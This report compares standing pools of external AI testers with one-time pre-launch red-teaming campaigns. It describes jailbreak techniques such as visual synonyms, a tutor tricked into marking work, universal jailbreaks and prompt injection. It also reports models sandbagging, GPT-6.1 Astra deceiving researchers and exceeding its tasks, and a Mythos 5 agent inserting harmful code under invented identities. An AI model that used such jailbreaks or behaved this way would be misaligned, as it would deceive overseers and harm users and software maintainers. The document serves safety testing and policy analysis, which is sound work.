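# Standing Pools of External AI Testers Compared with One-Time Campaigns Before Launch

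## What external testers do and how their work is organised

External testers are people or organisations outside an AI developer who probe its models for flaws with the developer's consent. Some are biologists, lawyers or professional hackers, and some work for government institutes. They try to make a model do something it should not do, or to find abilities its makers did not expect, and then record the result precisely enough for the developer to repeat it. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Microsoft all use external testers.

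Testers often find odd behaviour. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found it replying in an imitation of the user's voice. Testers of the image generator DALL-E got past its defences against sexual images with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden ones. Ahmad and colleagues consider outside testers particularly useful when a system is so new that no reliable benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) exists for it.

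Developers organise this work in three ways. A campaign is a testing effort with a fixed scope, model version and end date, usually before a launch. A standing pool is a roster of vetted testers whom the developer calls on repeatedly, or who test with no end date. A bounty is a reward for each valid flaw someone reports, and it may be open to anyone or only to people the developer invites.

### One session, from instructions to finding

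In an invented example, a developer has built a homework tutor for schoolchildren that should give hints but never the finished answer. The developer hires a retired maths teacher, who knows how pupils cheat, to test it. The steps in this example follow Ahmad and colleagues' account of OpenAI's practice.

The tester starts with written instructions that cover what the tutor can do, what already stops it from giving answers away, which risks matter most this time and how to record results. If the developer wants to learn about risks nobody has thought of, the instructions may leave her free to try whatever she likes. The interface she is given also affects what she will find. The chat window that pupils will use keeps her testing close to what pupils would do. Direct programmatic access lets her send hundreds of variants of one question. A specialised feedback platform can show her several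 replies to the same question side by side.

The interface connects to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model. The developer freezes it so that a result from Tuesday still holds on Thursday. The model was first trained to predict text and then went through post-training, which shapes how a model behaves and what it refuses. In this case, post-training taught the tutor to decline when a pupil asks for the solution.

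Refusal is one safeguard, a term that covers any measure against misuse, including filters, monitoring and account bans. Another common safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks harmful inputs and outputs. The tutor's classifier might hold back any reply that contains a final answer. Real classifiers can have several stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company's public safety report on the product, describes two stages for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the reply is safe to show.

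The teacher asks the tutor to solve 3x + 5 = 20, and it refuses. She says that she is a teacher, and it refuses again. Then she pastes in the work of an imaginary pupil who got x = 4 and asks the tutor to mark it. The tutor replies that the pupil made a mistake and that x is 5. She has found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The same trick works every time she tries it on fractions, geometry and a chemistry problem, so it is close to a universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one does not need to find a new jailbreak for each request. OpenAI made preventing them the core of its biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent.

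Her last task is to write the finding, which documents the flaw in enough detail for the developer to reproduce it. A general complaint such as "The tutor sometimes gives answers away" would not qualify. She attaches the exact conversations, names the category, rates the risk as low, medium or high, and explains the rating.

The developer must then judge whether the teacher's trick exposed a flaw, since correcting a pupil's mistake may be just what a tutor is for. Ahmad and colleagues call this sorting a key challenge after any campaign: staff must decide whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the model broke it, and where no policy applies they must write one or change what they want the model to do. If the trick counts as a flaw, the developer may retrain the model, adjust the classifier or rewrite the tutor's standing instructions. Once the tutor is in use, each of these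 is an update, meaning any change to a deployed system, whether to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its instructions, safeguards, tools or product settings. Months later, somebody may run a regression test, which repeats the teacher's prompts on a newer version to see whether the flaw has come back.

### Red teaming, expert probing and audit

Most of this work is called red teaming, in which people or programs probe a system in a structured way, acting as an adversary would. In automated red teaming, AI models generate the attacks, according to OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government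 in which a red team played the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security.

Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming became narrower when AI companies adopted it. A red team used to question the whole plan, including whether to go ahead with it, whereas AI companies mostly ask testers to attack an existing model. This criticism applies to standing pools as much as to campaigns, unless the developer brings the pool in early enough to question the design.

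OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red teaming from expert probing, in which specialists judge what a model is capable of. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts worked with a "helpful-only" model, which its developer had post-trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. The experts wrote their own biological scenarios, ran them from start to finish and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. Expert probing therefore estimates how much harm a model could do if the safeguards that red teamers test were to fail.

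*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Such an auditor would examine information security, models that the company uses only internally and how managers make safety decisions, and might interview staff. A red teamer reports to the developer, who wants to know what to fix, while an auditor's conclusions are also for users, insurers and regulators, who want to know whether to trust the company. If a red teamer finds no problems in a week, that does not certify the system. When OpenAI recruited its own network of testers, it described the network as a complement to third-party audits, which seems right.

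### From DALL-E 2 to government institutes

OpenAI has used external red teamers for its major launches since DALL-E 2 in 2022. That February, before the release, it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. In 2023 it set up the Red Teaming Network, a group of experts it could call on as needed, so that it would no longer depend on selecting testers separately before each major launch.

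By 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, had become regular testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with both that began as consultations and grew into testing before and after deployment. UK AISI started on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) stresses that this work was not tied to an individual launch. These testers differ from hired experts in their purpose. UK AISI says its work is meant to inform governments about the risks as well as to help developers secure their systems.

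In July 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which has two parts. The first is a set of unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, which leaves the labs free to study what they like. Only the second is a pool of testers, a network of specialists that Microsoft was building to join red teaming where its own staff lack the language or the technical background.

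Since then, developers have moved towards something more like auditing. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) named four outside organisations that would evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols include a secure on-site environment and discussions with employees. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 6 December 2026) reported that AI developers had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

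### Who tests, and when

External testing varies in who tests and when. The testers may be a lasting roster or people the developer recruits for the occasion, and they may work before a launch or continuously. All four combinations exist, so this history is not simply a move from one-time campaigns with strangers to continuous testing by regulars. The least obvious combination is continuous testing by new recruits, which a bounty can provide. For example, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March with no announced end date, for problems such as hidden text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent.

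| | Before a launch | Continuously |
|---|---|---|
| **Lasting roster** | ChatGPT agent, 2025: 16 members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, from May 2025 |
| **New recruits** | DALL-E 2, 2022: 23 invited researchers | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, from March 2026 |

The ChatGPT agent campaign shows how a standing roster can staff a one-time effort. OpenAI picked 16 people from its network, each with a doctorate relevant to biosafety and experience of earlier biosafety red teaming, and gave them a pre-launch version of the product. They sent in 179 submissions, including 110 in which they thought the model had behaved unsafely. They considered the other 69 safe but worth a second look, and in 25 of those the model had been too cautious. OpenAI found that 16 of the 179 exceeded its internal thresholds for biological risk, and before launch it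 either patched each one or decided on review that the content was allowed.

Programmes also move between categories. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent and then attacked the product after its release. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a bounty for GPT-5.5, which had a closing date, into an ongoing private programme that also covers later models. Past applicants did not have to reapply. The programme now resembles a standing pool in having a list of accepted testers and no end date.

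Testing at any single point misses something, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs by type of access. Testing an early snapshot without safeguards shows what the underlying model can do, but the results may be obsolete once the product is finished. A late snapshot with safeguards is closer to the released product but may still lack the monitoring and account bans that users will face. Only the deployed system has everything in place, but by then any flaw is already within users' reach.

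All this makes the programmes hard to compare. OpenAI concluded from its work with the two institutes that ongoing collaborations can go deeper and yield more than one-off evaluations before deployment. That may well be true, but UK AISI also had prototypes of the safeguards, could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and worked with account bans switched off. The Safety Bug Bounty, unlike the ChatGPT agent campaign, does not accept jailbreaks. When one arrangement yields more than another, the cause could be the testers' experience, the time they had, the access they got or what they were looking for.

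The choice between a campaign, a standing pool and a bounty turns on five questions:

1. What happens to test results when the model is updated? Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.
2. Do experienced testers find more than new ones? OpenAI hedged on this when it set up its network, and promised to emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns.
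3. How does the work wear people down? Thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material can cause psychological harm, and a small roster takes more of it per person.
4. What do testers and developers remember from one round to the next? The knowledge can sit in people's heads, which favours keeping the people, or in records and regression tests, which anyone can run.
5. How do findings change the model and its safeguards? A tester whose contract ended at launch may never see the fix, let alone try to break it.

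## The case for a testing campaign before each launch

The main argument for testing every model in a campaign before its release is that a flaw the developer fixes before launch never reaches users. This matters more for AI models than for most software because a later fix often cannot undo the damage. For example, if a chatbot explains to someone how to make a pathogen more dangerous, that person still has the explanation after the developer patches the model.

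The argument is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes. Anyone who downloads the weights can keep the flawed version for good and can also retrain it. Before launching its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore retrained it for harmful uses to try to estimate the worst a malicious user could do. Outside assessors then spent several weeks reviewing the method and results. This review would have been of little use a month after release, when people would already have had the weights. OpenAI reports that the assessors' recommendations changed the final experiment, and it published its reasons for rejecting the ones it did not adopt.

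A developer can also keep a model unchanged during testing before launch. The biosafety experts who tested ChatGPT agent all had a pre-launch version, so OpenAI's staff could compare their reports. After launch, a developer may adjust a filter between one tester's attempt and another's, so two testers may correctly report different results for the same jailbreak.

Bad test results are also easier to act on before launch, when the developer can still delay the model, release a narrower product or cancel. Withdrawing a model after launch takes something away from paying customers, so the developer would probably need worse results to do it.

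### Choosing the testers and the version

Because each campaign starts fresh, the developer can pick testers to suit whatever is new about the model. Ahmad and colleagues make this the first of four steps. The planners write down their open questions about the model and a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. They try to give each area of testing a hypothesis answering "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, experience with misleading images and bias mattered more. OpenAI's staff choose the initial areas because they have seen the early test results, and the external testers then refine or expand the list.

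The second step is to decide which versions of the model the testers will use. The third is to prepare the interfaces and instructions, which the maths teacher's session illustrated. The fourth is to sort the results, some of which become automated tests for later models.

Of these decisions, the choice of version does most to determine what a campaign can find. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

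| Version | What testing it can show | What testing it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch, no safeguards | The model's first signs of new abilities, early enough to guide post-training | How safe the product will be, or everything the finished model will be able to do |
| Before launch, some safeguards | Whether the model refuses when it should, and which abilities post-training has added | How safe the product will be, since other safeguards are still to come |
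| Before launch, safeguards on both the model and the surrounding system | Whether at least some of the filters around the model work | The effect of monitoring and account bans, which may still be missing |
| After launch | How the whole product holds up, including its tools and the enforcement of its rules | Anything in time to protect the first users |

The version of a model without safeguards is often not the best one for judging the model's abilities. If it has had no post-training, it is hard to use and gives less helpful answers, so a tester may underestimate it. The helpful-only models that OpenAI gave its biology experts avoid this problem because they have had post-training.

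OpenAI lets outside organisations that test for cyber and biological risks try models with and without safeguards. Testers can then assess what a model is able to do separately from how well the safeguards stop it. For GPT-5, some organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They used it to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test.

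The best way to run a campaign seems to be to work through the table in order as the product develops, if the developer has enough time. Testing only a single late snapshot leaves no time to rethink the post-training.

### What campaigns have found and changed

A campaign is well placed to catch flaws like GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices. The flaw came with a new ability, answering speech with speech, and OpenAI had little experience of how that ability might go wrong. In a released product, the flaw could have helped fraudsters and would have unsettled many other people. OpenAI wanted the assistant to speak only in a set of reference voices, so it used the testers' data to build safeguards and tests that detect any departure from those voices. These checks don't require a list of every voice the model might imitate, only the permitted ones. Because the testers had a wide range of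 voices and accents, OpenAI could also use their recordings to test the model's abilities and refusals with different speakers.

After testers used visual synonyms to get sexual images out of DALL-E, OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system. Testers of DALL-E 3 again found jailbreaks that produced sexual images, along with gaps in how the system handled self-harm and images that could spread misinformation. This is better evidence for repeating campaigns than for the failure of the first one, since a new image model can have new weaknesses in an area that its maker thought it had covered.

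Campaigns can be large. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards across three campaigns around the launches of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. That total includes both internal and external work, and OpenAI does not say how much was external.

All of these examples come from OpenAI, which chose what to publish. They show that campaigns find serious flaws and that the company fixes some of them before launch, but they don't show how many flaws remain at launch. At least two did in ChatGPT agent, where CAISI's continuing work later found two new security vulnerabilities.

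### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the design in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The institutes ran separate tests in biology, cybersecurity, software development and the strength of the safeguards. They asked the model questions with known answers, gave it tasks to do with software tools, had scientists watch it work, and tried to jailbreak it. They compared its performance with that of the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview to see how much difference the upgrade made.

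The difference between the upgraded Claude and the other models was mostly modest. Claude solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (32.5%), while the best of the other models solved 14 (35%). On the British institute's "apprentice" level tasks, Claude solved 36% and the best of the others solved 29%. In one American test, the models had to make another AI model faster or better, and a score of 100% matched the best human result. Claude averaged 57%, and the best comparison model averaged 48%. NIST warns that the smaller gaps may fall within the margin of error.

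On most of the multiple-choice biology research questions, the model did significantly worse than human experts. When the American institute piloted a version of the test that let the model use bioinformatics software, the model's scores rose and sometimes passed the experts'. If the testers had run out of time before the pilot, their report to Anthropic would have been more reassuring.

Both institutes also found the safeguards easy to get around. The American testers needed only publicly available jailbreaks, which worked in most cases. Anthropic had the findings before it released the model, but NIST does not say whether the company changed anything in response. NIST rightly points out that a model's built-in safeguards are only one protection against misuse, and that this result alone could not determine the model's risk. Still, the finding had no automatic consequence for the launch,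 and the institutes could do little more than report it.

### When tests stop a launch

In the clearest recent case of testing that stopped a release, the developer's own staff did the testing. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises press reports that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

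This is good evidence that a company can cancel a launch over test results, even when it expects the model to be a major improvement. It is weaker evidence for hiring outside testers. The decision may have been easier than it looks, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so customers only missed an upgrade.

Outside testers can add the most when staff want the launch to go ahead. Ahmad and colleagues list independence as one reason to use them, because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. OpenAI says that outside assessments inform its deployment decisions, and the biology experts' scores were part of the overall assessment for both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The experts therefore have influence over a launch but cannot veto it.

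### Governments and the weeks before launch

Two governments now want access to models in the same few weeks, but the UK did not get it for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic launched that model on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. It has the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.1 but lets vetted users do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that the public version blocks. Anthropic let US organisations test it before launch, but not UK AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that this was the institute's first exclusion from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

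Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, explains that UK AISI could still find problems in Mythos 5.1 after launch, but had missed the period when its findings could change the safeguards beforehand. The institute had a particular reason to test the model, because a few weeks earlier it had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project and invented identities to win over a maintainer. A person rejected the code, and the institute had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, against roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but UK AISI had no chance to check that improvement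 before launch.

Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes an official's reason, "Because they're American companies". Press reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) suggested that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. The administration had reportedly changed its position by 11 October (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Developers had always given UK AISI access voluntarily, so they could end it at any launch, by choice or under pressure from a foreign government.

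The American government's own access to models is based on an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, says that officials are to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and deciding which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order says that it creates no mandatory licensing or clearance, so on paper the government can examine a model but cannot block its release.

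In practice, the line between voluntary and mandatory review is less clear. In June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default", as quoted in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk-analysis firm RANE. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, calls the administration's framework voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing those models with other governments.

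### Short windows, unfinished products and launch dates

The most common complaint about campaigns is that they are too short. NIST accepts this about its own work, calling the Claude findings preliminary and saying more time could have widened them. It describes its access only as a "limited period", without giving the number of days. Companies also bargain over the length. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a draft of the June order allowed the government up to 90 days and that some industry officials pushed for 14.

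Defenders of campaigns can answer that total hours matter more than days, since fifty people can put in 5,000 hours in two and a half working weeks. A large team works well when the task is broad, such as testing hundreds of biological questions in a dozen languages. It works less well when testers must first learn how a complicated system fits together, because fifty beginners can't replace one person who has studied it for months. The better answer is to start earlier. UK AISI, for instance, was attacking prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards about two months before ChatGPT agent came out.

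Starting early also means that testers spend more of their time on a version of the product that nobody will use. A version without account bans may look easier to abuse than the released product will be, while one without its final tools may look less capable. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which measures how well the models break into a simulated company network, warns that its results do not reflect public use because testers used the models with cyber safeguards disabled. Such a test is still worth running because it gives an idea of what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, although it does not measure how likely they are to fail.

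A limited release narrows the gap between the version testers examine and the product people use. GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5.1 both went to small groups of approved users first. Testers who join at that stage can attack the real product, with its monitoring in place, while few people are exposed to its flaws. Their results describe a product in use at first, though they will still become outdated once the developer starts updating the model.

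Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. The developer sets the launch date, chooses the testers and usually pays them. OpenAI also reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. It says that no payment depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to please the company. But testers who hope to be invited back still have a reason to be agreeable. Early access is also valuable in itself, and Ahmad and colleagues worry that it gives testers an unfair lead in research or business.

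The obvious remedy is to decide in advance which results would delay the launch, to avoid arguing about it in the final week. Ahmad and colleagues want people outside the company to set these thresholds, and want a way to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers find. OpenAI itself set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet.

Frequent launches make it harder to run a separate campaign before each one. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, followed it with Sol and Luna on the 22nd, and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October. 30-day testing windows before each of these launches would have overlapped. Ahmad and colleagues write that external campaigns take a lot of time and money, and doubt that organisations with fewer resources could run them at scale. A developer that releases something every few weeks will probably keep full campaigns for major launches and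 check the others more lightly. This is sensible as long as the developer can tell beforehand which launches are major. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's biology scores jumped once the model had the right software, which suggests that this is not always obvious.

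## The case for a standing pool of experts

When models come out every few weeks, a developer that recruits new testers for each launch keeps paying people to learn the same system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), red teamers who have worked with the company over many launches are "not starting from scratch for each new model" because they know how it classifies forbidden content and how its safeguards work, and can refine their attacks more efficiently.

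Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that returning testers find different flaws, not just the same ones faster. It accepts that a single evaluation has value, but says sustained work allows outsiders to "develop deep system expertise and uncover more complex vulnerabilities". OpenAI seems to mean much the same when it says ongoing collaborations "can go deeper" than one-off evaluations.

Suppose the maths teacher who tested the homework tutor comes back for its second version. She remembers that it gave away the answer when asked to mark a pupil's work, so she can spend her first hour checking the fix and the rest of the day looking for related tricks. A new tester would spend that first hour reading the instructions. The saving hardly matters for a tutor with one classifier, but it could matter a great deal for a product like ChatGPT agent, which has several layers of safeguards. Some flaws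 may only appear when two layers interact, and a tester has to understand both to look for them.

Keeping the same testers also makes results easier to compare over time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but its records of how long this takes suggest that safeguards are improving. Between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold. If a different team had tested each model, the increase might have come from differences between the teams.

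Even the same team changes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls time a rough measure and says his team's attacks become more sophisticated whenever the defences improve. If so, the 40-fold figure probably understates how much harder the second model was to break.

Developers have set up standing pools in quite different ways, and these arguments fit some of them much better than others.

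### OpenAI's experts on call

OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest for its Red Teaming Network, including chemistry, cybersecurity, child safety, law and linguistics. It looked for people with proven expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, preferably from a wide range of countries and fluent in more than one language. Applicants did not need technical skills or experience with AI.

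Members may test a new model or one already in use. OpenAI pays them for the time they spend on a project. They work under non-disclosure agreements and may have to keep what they learn confidential indefinitely, although they can still publish other research. Between projects, they can discuss red teaming with one another.

Members of OpenAI's network can commit as little as five to ten hours a year. That is too little time to learn a complicated set of safeguards, so Anthropic's argument about deep expertise does not really apply to the network. OpenAI does not seem to have wanted the same people to serve for long, since it picks members to suit each project and promised to emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns. The network's advantages are speed and range. If a new model turns out to be unusually persuasive, for example, OpenAI can call on psychologists it has already vetted.

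It is unclear whether the network is maintaining its membership. When applications closed on 1 December 2023, OpenAI wrote that it might reopen them "in the near future", but it does not appear to have held another open round in the three years since. Without new members, the network will shrink as people change jobs or lose interest. OpenAI may be adding people privately, and it has another way to find biology testers. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) combined new applications with invitations to "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers".

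The network also seems to have little public record of its own. OpenAI has published many red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts. In the card for ChatGPT agent, it took the unusual and helpful step of stating that the 16 biosafety testers came from the network. When a card omits this, readers cannot tell which findings came from network members.

For longer work, OpenAI also goes back to organisations it has worked with before. Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They looked for universal jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity, both by hand and with automated tools, and OpenAI says that it mitigated everything they found before launch. Testers who spend several weeks on each launch could plausibly develop expertise that they could not develop in five hours a year.

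### Continuous testing by government institutes

UK AISI's work with OpenAI comes closest to what supporters of standing pools have in mind. From May 2025, and through the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, the institute repeatedly attacked prototypes of the biological safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. OpenAI says the two teams met roughly once a week, with its technical staff joining to work on specific problems. OpenAI also built special configurations for the institute to test, based on findings from earlier rounds, which would have been hard to fit into a campaign with a fixed scope.

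The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks that got past the monitoring system. Others described mistakes in OpenAI's configuration of the product, which let harmful content through without triggering any check. The reports led to changes in the product, the classifiers and the enforcement of OpenAI's rules.

By the end of this period, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get a universal jailbreak past the complete system. They also triggered many warnings while developing one, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker doing the same. The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

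Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested these on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment and kept testing afterwards. During critical phases, the teams could contact each other daily. The institutes found weaknesses to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions make a model do something its designers did not intend, and several ways to disguise a harmful request so that the classifiers missed it. They also built a system that automatically improves a weak attack, and used it to produce a universal jailbreak.

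The testers tailored some of their jailbreaks to Anthropic's particular defences. One would expect this from people who had studied a system for a long time. One would also expect it from people who had read the design documents, and these testers had done that too. Both companies gave the institutes far more than an ordinary user gets:

| | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to both institutes |
|---|---|---|
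| **Versions of the system** | Prototype safeguards and helpful-only models | Prototype safeguards, and models ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
| **Internal documents** | Guidance on what counts as biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known vulnerabilities, and the exact requests that the safeguards should block |
| **View of the safeguards at work** | The reasoning of the monitoring models | The classifiers' scores |
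| **Contact** | Meetings about once a week | Daily channels in critical phases |

The total number of flaws is probably larger than OpenAI's dozen or so reports suggest. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), wrote that its biosecurity work with the two companies had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". The institute had tested more than 30 models by then.

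Few other testers could sustain this work. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government funding. CAISI, the American institute, was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026, though by May of that year it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

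CAISI's arrangements have also become more lasting. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. They cover testing before and after release and allow work in classified settings. CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a spokesperson called them "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

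Microsoft announced an agreement with the British institute on the same day. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that better evaluation methods depend on "sustained collaboration" and that one-off testing is not enough. Anthropic wants testers to learn about its system, while Microsoft also wants everyone to get better at testing, for example by developing shared datasets and reproducible procedures.

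UK AISI was still finding ways around OpenAI's safeguards in 2026. Over several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, it reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

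A supporter of standing pools can fairly count this as a success, because the testers kept finding serious flaws that OpenAI could then work on. But after a year of repeated testing, the institute could still break the cyber safeguards. This is probably partly because the work in 2025 was on biology, and the models had become much better at cyberattacks since then.

### Microsoft's alliance

Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, is a much looser arrangement. Its gifts to 18 university labs do not oblige anyone to test a Microsoft product. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports a $25,000 gift to Tseng's lab at the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) announced a gift of the same size to its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 labs received that much, Microsoft gave away $450,000. At an American university,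 $25,000 does not usually cover a doctoral student for a year, so a gift of that size could not pay for continuous testing, but it is also too small to make a lab dependent on Microsoft.

Some of the labs study how people could attack or manipulate AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. Siva Kumar writes that Microsoft wants to increase independent safety research and build long-term collaboration between academics and its security teams. A lab that receives a gift might later supply testers or a new method of attack, but the arrangement doesn't require it to.

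Some of these relationships already existed. Before moving to Washington in 2026, Tseng was a postdoctoral fellow at Microsoft Research and contributed to the company's AI safety work. This is no reason to doubt her research, and a company starting a network will naturally turn to people whose work it knows. Her case is also weak evidence about the other 17 labs. Still, a developer that wants outside perspectives should check how many of the outsiders it consults used to work for it.

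The other half of EXTRA, the network of specialists, is closer to a standing pool because its members will take part in red teaming directly. They could fill gaps in a team's skills. For example, a team without a Tamil speaker will struggle to find a flaw that appears only in Tamil.

This is a good argument for hiring a Tamil speaker, but it applies just as well to a one-time campaign. Keeping that person on a roster mainly saves having to find someone again. Siva Kumar does not say how many specialists Microsoft wants, what it will pay them or how much access they will get, so it is too early to judge whether they will be able to learn a system in depth.

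### Time or access?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports a controlled comparison between returning and new testers, and both are describing their own partnerships. They may well be right that long relationships produce better findings, but the institutes' unusual access could also explain much of what they found.

Access helps because it shows testers why an attack failed. An ordinary attacker who gets a refusal has to guess which safeguard caused it, while a tester who can read the monitoring model's reasoning knows what to change. OpenAI acknowledges that UK AISI found some failures this way that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding. AISI says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but it does not say there that the length of the relationship helped.

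Anthropic lists deeper access and sustained work as separate lessons, but its testers had both, so its experience can't show how much each contributed. The same is true of the four organisations that tested GPT-5.6, which had worked with OpenAI for a long time and also received what OpenAI calls "unprecedented access" to the internals of its safeguards, including live feedback from the classifiers.

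Besides their access, the institutes have expertise in national security that few private testers can match. They probably also spent more hours testing than a typical campaign allows, which should produce more findings even if the testers learn nothing along the way. Developers presumably invite back the people who did well the first time, so returning testers would look better than newcomers even if experience made no difference.

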